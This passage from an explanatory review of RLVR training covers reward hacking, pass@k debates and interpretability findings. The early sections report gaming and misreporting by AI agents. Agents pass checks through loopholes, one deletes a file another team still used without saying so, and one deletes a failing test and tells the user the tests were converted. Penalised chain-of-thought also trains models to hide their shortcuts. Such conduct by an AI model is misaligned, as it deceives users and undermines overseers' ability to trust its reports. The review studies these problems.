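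The second remedy adds one of the two measures to the reward, so that an attempt is rewarded both for its answer and for reasoning that leads to it. Training on either measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into the chain, so the researchers tested the chains again after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains did not disappear. The bonus did not reliably help on tasks where the model almost never succeeded, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

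These results come from small models and mostly short puzzles. A model may well be able to rotate a small grid without writing anything down, but it is much less likely to solve a competition problem that way when its successful attempts run to thousands of tokens. The finding that the text is unnecessary therefore probably applies least to the hardest problems.

### Reward hacking through flawed checks

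In the cases so far, the answers that passed were correct, but a flawed verifier can also pass wrong ones. The Fibonacci verifier tests only three inputs, so a program that returns the right numbers for those three and 0 for everything else earns the full reward, even though it is useless. More tests would catch this program, but a coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) can also rewrite the tests, delete them or look for the answer key.

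Reward hacking is rewarded because the output passes the check, which also makes it hard to count. Researchers usually rely on human readers or other language models to judge whether it occurred, but Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both unreliable and instead plants a loophole in each task so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. The resulting count is dependable for the planted loopholes, though an agent might also find others.

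How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports cheating rates on ordinary tasks for agents built on 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

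Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0% in Gray Swan's figures, so the rates of one developer's models can differ by a factor of almost eight. This kind of training evidently doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating, but the scores don't show what lowered the rate.

Test scenarios may also prompt more misbehaviour than everyday work does. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format failed to convert one test. It deleted that test, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted. No verifier was rewarding the agent in this session. One would expect this behaviour from an agent trained against a check that only detects failing tests, but the session records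 cannot show where the agent learned it.

### Penalising what the model writes

This agent's reasoning revealed that it was cheating, so one possible remedy is to read the chain of thought during training and penalise any attempt that talks about cheating. Google did this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

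Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report for a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of words related to hacking, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

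Suppose two attempts use the same trick to pass the tests, and only one mentions it in the reasoning. Only that attempt receives the penalty, so the silent attempt has the higher advantage and training makes silence more probable. The logic is the same as in the theorem, with "silent" and "open" in place of "sound" and "unsound". Training does not discourage the trick itself, because an attempt that uses it without mentioning it keeps its full reward.

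Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. However, the run with the penalty was a single small one, and the count of shortcuts is an estimate. The danger is still serious enough that Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the run with the penalty as an example of why.

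Yu and colleagues' second remedy also rewards the chain of thought, so the same worry applies to some degree. Their bonus is harder to earn by changing the wording, because it depends on whether the answer follows from the chain, whereas a model could avoid Google's penalty by leaving something out. A model might still learn to raise the chain's causal importance by not settling on an answer until the last line.

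Researchers can also look for cheating in a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes (simple classifiers) that detect it. Such a signal doesn't establish that models "know" they are cheating, as the title says. This hardly matters for catching cheating, as long as the signal stays readable. But if a developer made the signal part of the reward, training might remove it without stopping the cheating.

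### Rewards for steps and for proofs

Most of these problems arise because the whole attempt gets a single score. Step-level rewards (also called process rewards) score each step of the reasoning separately. They can show where an attempt went wrong and withhold reward from a right answer that rests on a bad argument. In DeepSeek's 2024 work on mathematics, rewarding steps did somewhat better than rewarding outcomes.

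Even an imperfect judge can change which method training favours. In the earlier example where guessing beat working the problem out, α was 0.6 and β was 0.8. Suppose a judge catches three quarters of the guesses that reach the right answer, and wrongly rejects one in ten of the sound solutions. Working the problem out now earns an average reward of 0.54 and guessing earns 0.2, so training favours the sound method.

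Such a judge is hard to find and to keep accurate. A program that tested only whether each line was true would pass the pupil's work, because 16/64 does equal 1/4. The judge has to assess whether each line follows from the one before, and for reasoning in ordinary language that generally requires another language model. This brings back the learned judge that verifiable rewards were supposed to replace, and because training favours the bad arguments that the judge misses, the share it catches falls below three quarters. DeepSeek left step rewards out of R1 partly for this reason and partly because a step is hard to define. Wen and colleagues, whose own judge sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same chain of reasoning, list lightweight, reliable judges of reasoning among the field's needs.

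Formal proof removes the need for a learned judge. A proof checker such as Lean has no rule for crossing out matching digits, so a proof that depended on one would fail. An invalid proof earns no reward unless the checker has a bug, so β in the theorem is practically zero. For tasks that can be put in this form, formal checking is a very strong response to the problem of right answers with wrong reasons.

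But the checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as entered. If someone enters 16/64 = 1/4 in Lean without specifying that the numbers are fractions, Lean treats them as whole numbers and rounds division down. Both sides are then 0, so the checker accepts the proof, and it would also accept 16/64 = 1/5. Somebody has to make sure that the formal statement means what the original question meant, and rewarding a model for accepted proofs does not train it to point out a mismatch.

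Even when the model proves the right statement, the proof can be a single line that calls Lean's built-in arithmetic. That line proves that 16/64 is 1/4, but it is almost no evidence of what the model could do with a fraction elsewhere. Longer proofs give more evidence, but a proof checker, like a judge of steps, can only examine what the model wrote. The girl who could divide by fractions but not count half-litre glasses might write a valid derivation of 6 ÷ ½ = 12 and still say that the jug fills three glasses.

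## Whether training adds abilities or makes old ones more reliable

When a model's average score rises, it may be solving new problems or solving the same ones more often. To find out which, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the ordinary average score. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

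Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts gave the correct sum of the primes below 20, which is 77. Of the 70 ways to choose four of those eight attempts, 15 include only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

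Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. Training then raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its rate on B to 0%.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But beyond about 35 attempts, the base model solves more, because the trained model can no longer solve B.

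### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in almost every comparison they made. For mathematics, they took three Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion), and compared each with a version trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

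The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a training run by the team itself, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained models' solutions were new. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. They then took 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two AIME problems and measured the probability the base model assigned to them. It was about the same as for the base model's own most typical answers. Two problems is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the other findings. The team concluded that current RLVR makes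 a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models' internal activity.

Distillation, in which developers fine-tune a small model on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's chains of thought, and its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. Distillation had therefore taught the small model to solve more problems than its base version could, which RLVR had not done. However, R1 is a far larger model that itself went through RLVR, and the comparison doesn't show how R1 acquired the abilities that the small model learned from it.

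Yue and colleagues point out that even a program writing random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts, so not everything a base model might produce counts as something it can already do. Their argument depends on the base model succeeding within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

### Lucky guesses

Wen and colleagues, whose theorem is that rewarding right answers usually favours sound reasoning, object that pass@k also counts lucky guesses. This is a serious worry on the AIME, where each problem has 1,000 possible answers. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

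They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. The formula is the same, except that c is now the number of such attempts. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version the DAPO team had trained. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended.

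The trained model's advantage was much less clear on the easier benchmarks MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already reason to the answer within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement over the base model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning themselves. They took the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses hardly matter on GSM8K. But GSM8K consists of school problems, and the two teams disagree about the AIME. On hard AIME problems, the hand check found sound reasoning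 on 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and on 4 of 6 for the trained model, but this is too small a sample to settle the disagreement.

Wen and colleagues' evidence has a different weakness because it relies on the same language-model judge as their measurements of soundness. The trained model stayed ahead of the base model under both the loosest and the strictest way of counting the judge's verdicts. Counting both ways protects against random mistakes by the judge, but not against a consistent bias. If the judge fails chains of reasoning that skip steps, a base model that found the right idea could be marked down for how it wrote out the solution.

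Lucky guesses probably explain a good part of the base model's late catch-up on the AIME, but they can't explain the crossings in general, because Yue and colleagues also found the crossing in programming, where guessing is much less of a problem. In the abstract of a later version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report that RLVR extends what models can solve in programming too.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

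If RLVR mainly brings out what a model can already do, it might work even when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. They ran GRPO for 300 steps with several rewards.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
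| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a marked box | 13.8 |

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Random rewards should push each token's probability up about as often as down, but the clipping limit holds back rare tokens much more than common ones. The pushes therefore don't quite cancel, and habits that were already common become more common. One of this model's habits is to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. It did so in 65% of answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

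The increased use of code explains only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share that used code from 65% to 90% would have lifted the score from 49% to about 58%, which accounts for about 8 of the 21 points gained.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than all the models Shao and colleagues tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

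The effect also depends on the model. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reported gains from such rewards with a Llama model, but only on two kinds of task. A related experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in the training data with wrong ones. Qwen's mathematics training tolerated up to 70% wrong answers, whereas Llama did worse at 50%.

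Leaked test problems can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study used saved copies of an OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and another from shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to selected, more task-focused text. Both copies trained on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the earlier copy had written the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5.

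In the best of 16 runs, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but picking out that run requires knowing the right answers. The difference between the two copies' averages is better evidence. Both copies received identical training, so the difference must come from what the later one had already learned.

A gain under random rewards has to come from the base model, because the reward contains nothing else to learn from. So a 20-point rise on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of a new ability, at least for Qwen models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that many papers measure their gains from base scores that are too low. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the score a base model gets when its prompt includes a few worked examples, which requires no training. Correct rewards can still do more than random ones, as they clearly did on the 2025 AIME.

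### Problems that become solvable

A pass@k curve can fall even as the model starts solving new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some of them became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but other problems that had been solvable became unsolvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur mostly among problems that the base model solves only rarely, like problem B in the example.

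A model that solves fewer problems after training may still have learned to solve some new ones. *What Broke & Why* reports that training raised a Qwen3-14B model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" the model's abilities. But the drop in pass@64 shows only that the model lost more problems than it gained at 64 attempts.

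*ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, tested much longer training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike those in its earlier training, but levelled off on others.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a new ability could arise from combining simple skills. The researchers invented four small systems of rules so that the models could not have seen the problems before. In one system, modelled on the Enigma cipher machine, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25. The model adds two groups of three letters position by position, starting again from A after Z, so ACZ plus BBC is BDB. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100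 steps of GRPO on 12,800 problems with a single operation each, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five operations in a row.

Before training, the models failed many of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training only on shorter problems, they had a success rate of at least one in eight on 22.6% of the problems they had always failed, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

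Wang and colleagues explain this by the way step accuracies multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time gets five steps in a row right 0.3^5 = 0.24% of the time. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the model gets all five right 0.7^5 = 16.8% of the time. Slightly more than doubling the accuracy of each step therefore makes the model about 70 times more likely to solve the whole problem. The models' results fit this explanation well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 between the product of the step accuracies and the success rate on whole problems.

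But the same arithmetic weakens the claim that the base models couldn't do these problems. At 0.24% per attempt, a model would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it would succeed at least once 92% of the time. Some of the "impossible" problems may only have needed more attempts. The study also found that the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single steps they had been good at before.

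**Curricula.** In ordinary RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore gave a model help with problems at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, they tested the model with 256 attempts at every training problem and selected 20 to 43 that it solved very rarely or not at all. A teacher model wrote solutions to these problems, and the team fine-tuned the model on the solutions before training it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

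Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models, compared with 0.5 points below after ordinary RLVR. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. These counts are rough because they don't always match the paper's percentages. For one Qwen model, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems, but the table lists 86.

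The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, and the team did not test a model that received the solutions without the reinforcement learning, so the result can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The base scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME reasoning scored 0% on the 2024 AIME here on its first attempt, and solved only 16.7% of the problems in 256 attempts. The test setup probably lowered its scores, so it may already have been able to solve some of the problems it failed.

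The results for ordinary RLVR also vary widely around the average of −0.5. On the 2025 AIME, it raised one Qwen model's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did. On MATH-500, it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Generalizing from either result alone would be a mistake.

### What would reconcile the findings

Nobody outside the developer knows what most models' pretraining text contained, so it's hard to tell what is new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models from scratch. The models were tiny, with 100 million parameters, and learned only from artificial arithmetic problems with stories about zoos or schools. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. The team then ran GRPO on problems from one of four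 ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128. An attempt counted only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses. The program that generated the problems could check each step, so the team didn't need a language model as judge.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the team trained on. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern. On problems with more than 10 operations, training on those with 11 to 14 always raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. These training problems were just beyond the pretraining range, and the base model could still solve some of them occasionally. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond that range.

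The models also needed some exposure to the type of story during pretraining. In another experiment, the pretraining text included a second type of story only in the simplest problems. Reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to the second type when these problems made up 0.1% of the text or less, but succeeded when they made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

These conditions fit most of the results above. Pretraining covers school mathematics and common programming tasks heavily, so RLVR has little to add and mostly makes success more frequent. Wang and colleagues' invented rule systems were new to the models, but their steps were simple enough to learn. Wen and colleagues found a clear gain on the AIME and hardly any on easier benchmarks. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast within one model. Reinforcement learning straight from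 a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but it only sharpened the model once the model had studied correct solutions to the same questions.

The effect of longer training also depends on how much a model already knows and could forget. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were much more common than others, then trained it with GRPO. Practice on the rare digits raised pass@k at first but lowered it later, as the network forgot the common ones. In language models too, they found that training on hard problems did most to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them made it worse at easy problems. In an unfamiliar field, a model has few existing abilities to lose, so its overall performance improves, while in mathematics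 forgetting can cancel out the gains. This would explain why *ProRL* found growth mainly on difficult or unfamiliar tasks.

The explanation is plausible, but its cleanest support comes from tiny models and artificial problems. For ordinary models, the claim that the base model had seen little of a task is often a guess that researchers make after they know the result. The experiments described here also stop at 32 billion parameters, so they can't show what happens when the largest developers train much bigger models for longer.

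### Whether reliability is an ability

Part of the dispute is about how to describe the same results. Yue and colleagues count a base model as able to solve a problem if it succeeds once in several hundred attempts. Wang and colleagues require a success rate of at least one in eight. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 90%, the model has become more reliable by the first standard and has gained an ability by the second.

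Wang and colleagues are closer to ordinary usage. Most people wouldn't say that someone can play a piano piece if they get through it once in 50 tries. One right answer among 256 from the base model is also of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. If a proof checker or a good set of tests can identify the right answer, rare successes become valuable, and losing problem B is a real loss. Advice and essays have no such check, so pass@1 is much closer to what the user gets.

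Reliability matters even more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 61% of the time. Training that only makes existing abilities more reliable can therefore let an agent complete long tasks that it would almost always have failed before.

Still, only the stricter standard shows where the solution came from. If a base model already writes a correct proof once in 256 attempts, pretraining supplied everything the proof needed. A developer who wants the model to solve quite different problems would have reason to improve pretraining or use a teacher model before paying for more reinforcement learning of the same kind.

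Neither answer settles whether the model understands what it is doing. Suppose the girl who divides fractions by rule used to forget to turn the second fraction upside down, and practice fixes this. She becomes more reliable but understands division no better. If her teacher then shows her a rule for taking square roots, she can solve problems she could never solve before, perhaps with just as little idea of why the rule works. The boy who understood division may also have made careless slips that practice would fix, and in a pass@k test his improvement would look exactly like hers.

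## What changes inside the model

If a developer has released a language model's parameters, researchers can look beyond its test scores for evidence of what it has learned. They can read every number the network computes while producing an answer, compare those numbers before and after training, and change them to see what happens.

### Probes, features and interventions

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for that token (its activation), adds to those numbers and passes the result on. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model used in much of this work, the list has 1,536 numbers and goes through 28 layers. The final list determines the probabilities for the next token.

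A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across many of them. The oldest method is the probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to recognise, say, whose turn it is in a board game. If it succeeds on new positions, the activations must contain that information. But the network may carry information without using it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that probe results need careful interpretation.

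A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of patterns, called features, without researchers choosing a property to look for in advance. It represents each activation as a sum of a few features. Researchers then look at the tokens on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "start of a new step". A crosscoder does the same for two or more models at once, which shows which features the models share and which belong mainly to one of them.

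To find out whether a feature matters, researchers have to intervene while the model is running. They either add the feature's pattern to the activations, which is called steering, or remove it, which is called ablation.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | A recognisable pattern became stronger or weaker | Whether the pattern affects the answer, and which patterns the dictionary missed |
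| Steering | Adding the pattern is enough to produce a behaviour | Whether training produced the behaviour in the same way |
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on the pattern | Whether the pattern does the work or its removal merely disrupts something else |

### How far the parameters move

The simplest comparison is to subtract the old parameters from the new ones, and the differences are tiny. *What Broke & Why* reports that in a 200-step run on a model with 14.8 billion parameters, no parameter moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the parameters in its group.

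Other studies describe the update as sparse, meaning that most parameters do not change. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) cites work by Mukherjee and colleagues in which RLVR changed 5–30% of the parameters. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports that training only those parameters gives the same result as training all of them. But *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* also reports that training a random selection of less than 1% of the parameters is enough, so the new skill does not seem to be located in any particular selection.

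The update is simple in another way too. A layer's parameters form large tables of numbers, or matrices. The change to a matrix with 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns has about 2.4 million entries, and mathematicians can break it down into a sum of much simpler matrices, ordered by size. The largest of these is the rank-1 part:

ΔW₁ = σuvᵀ

Here u and v are lists of 1,536 numbers each, and σ is a single number that sets the size of this part. Adding this part to a layer makes its output include more of the pattern u, in proportion to how much of the pattern v the layer's input contains.

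*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the rank-1 parts alone largely reproduce the trained model's performance. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept only the rank-1 part during training. Every ten steps of GRPO, they replaced the accumulated change with this part, scaled up to the size of the whole change. Rewards on the training problems were clearly lower than under ordinary GRPO, but performance on the test problems was only slightly worse.

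Ye and colleagues infer that the rest of the update preserves abilities other than reasoning. When they kept only the enlarged rank-1 parts of the update in the DAPO team's 32-billion-parameter model, its score for following instructions fell from 53.4 to 46.7 and its score on a safety test fell from 86.6 to 82.2. But the enlargement itself might have lowered the scores, because the rank-1 part makes up little of the total change and has to be enlarged a great deal to match it.

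Ye and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the pattern, but it applies to networks that learn by imitation too, so it can't explain what is distinctive about RLVR. Their reason is that each token contributes a rank-1 matrix to the gradient, and the update averages these contributions. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) cites a more promising argument, that a model that learns from its own attempts tends towards solutions that change its probabilities as little as possible.

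A small change to the parameters can still have a large effect on the model's behavior. Suppose that, partway through a proof, the model gives a probability of 0.50 to a token that begins a hopeless approach and 0.49 to one that begins a good approach. A slight adjustment can reverse the order, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different. A chain of thought with thousands of tokens has many such points. The size of an update is therefore a poor measure of how much the model improved.

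### Formatting features in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied what the changes do by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saving 13 copies, including the model before training. For each layer they studied, they trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all 13 copies and kept it fixed. They did this because, if each copy had its own autoencoder, feature 500 in one dictionary would not correspond to feature 500 in the next. The main dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. They measured how much each feature's average activity changed.

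The changes were small and gradual, with about ten features accounting for most of them. They were also concentrated near the output. The largest change in layer 27 was more than four times the largest in layer 6. (The parameters themselves change mostly in the middle layers, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026). The two findings are compatible, since a change in the middle of a network can show up most strongly further on.)

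The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic signs, the boundaries of formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Features for connecting phrases and for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. This suggests that training mainly changed how the model lays out a solution.

Layout matters because a correct answer earned a reward only if it appeared between the required markers. On one school problem, the untrained model worked out the right answer, 7, but left out the markers and received no reward. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the markers. Du and colleagues therefore scored every answer twice, once strictly and once ignoring the format. They also steered the untrained model by adding the features that training had strengthened.

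| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-blind accuracy | Answers with the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Before training, with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy without changing the parameters. Adding random patterns did not have this effect, and doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero.

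The reported margins of error correspond to 120 test problems, so under strict scoring the original model got 6 right, the steered model 23 and the trained model 21. The steered model's two-problem lead over the trained one is too small to be meaningful. When format is ignored, the scores are 33, 40 and 37. Training added only four right answers there, so this short run provides hardly any evidence that the model became better at mathematics.

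The gain was larger after a further 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Format-blind accuracy was 0.408, compared with 0.300 at the start, and 98% of answers had the markers. The scores again fit a test of 120 problems, which would make this a gain of 13 problems, probably but not certainly a real improvement. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved gradually. A short experiment will therefore tend to find formatting changes, regardless of what a longer one would find.

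Du and colleagues then tested whether the newly solved problems had been out of reach before training. They used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 29 school word problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem counted as wrong if the model failed it in a single answer, always choosing the most probable token. When the untrained model made 64 random attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5% of its attempts were correct, so these problems were well within its ability. This is good evidence that training made the model more reliable on school problems, but problems this easy were unlikely to reveal a new ability.

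Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy almost as much as reinforcement learning did on easy problems, but much less on harder ones. On the school problems of GSM8K, the examples raised the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning from 0.396 to 0.748, while the trained model scored 0.760 without examples. On the competition problems of MATH-500, the examples raised it from 0.360 to only 0.452, while the trained model scored 0.614.

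Some evidence of what changes comes from Du and colleagues, who identified a small set of features connected with arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model reduced its format-blind accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. But adding the arithmetic features to the untrained model raised its accuracy by only 0.06, whereas training raised it by about 0.34. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the untrained model. Training may have taught the model to keep a calculation going, which adding a fixed pattern of activity could not do.

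*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that the base model can already perform operations such as checking a result or going back a step, and that training teaches it when to use them. If so, a search for new features could easily find none, because the change would be in the timing.

The study's dictionary could also have missed new features, because it leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Du and colleagues also measured the changes in feature activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, they again found that formatting features grew most, but their ablation experiments on these models were inconclusive. The abstract's conclusion that reinforcement learning "primarily elicits capabilities the model already possesses" fairly describes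 the short runs but is too broad for RLVR in general.

### Whether training creates new features

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared two copies of the same model trained on the same mathematics data, one by imitating complete solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. They used crosscoders to compare features in Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and repeated the comparison on a Llama model. Imitation produced many features that hardly existed in the original model and nearly erased some that did. Reinforcement learning caused few changes of either kind.

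Shi and colleagues looked at general-knowledge questions that the original model had answered wrongly and the reinforced model correctly. A small set of features, 50 in one model and 16 in the other, was consistently more active in the reinforced model. Removing these features made 14% to 46% of its answers wrong again, depending on the test and the model. Strengthening them in the original model corrected 12.5% to 56% of its mistakes. They conclude that the original model already had the knowledge it needed.

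The higher figures support them, but the lower ones are weak evidence. The multiple-choice questions were selected because the original model had got them wrong every time, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only improve the score. Guessing among four options would correct a quarter of them. A comparison with randomly chosen features, like the one Du and colleagues made, would help to separate the effect of these particular features from the effect of any disturbance.

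Other studies do find new features. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examined features that make the word "wait" more or less likely and found many that were specific to a model tuned for reasoning. Steering with some of them made the model finish its answer or reason for longer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped training problems by difficulty and, for each group, counted the features that became more closely associated with reasoning words only under training on that group. Easy problems produced 5 such features, medium problems produced 4, and hard problems, which the original model had failed in all eight attempts, produced 35.

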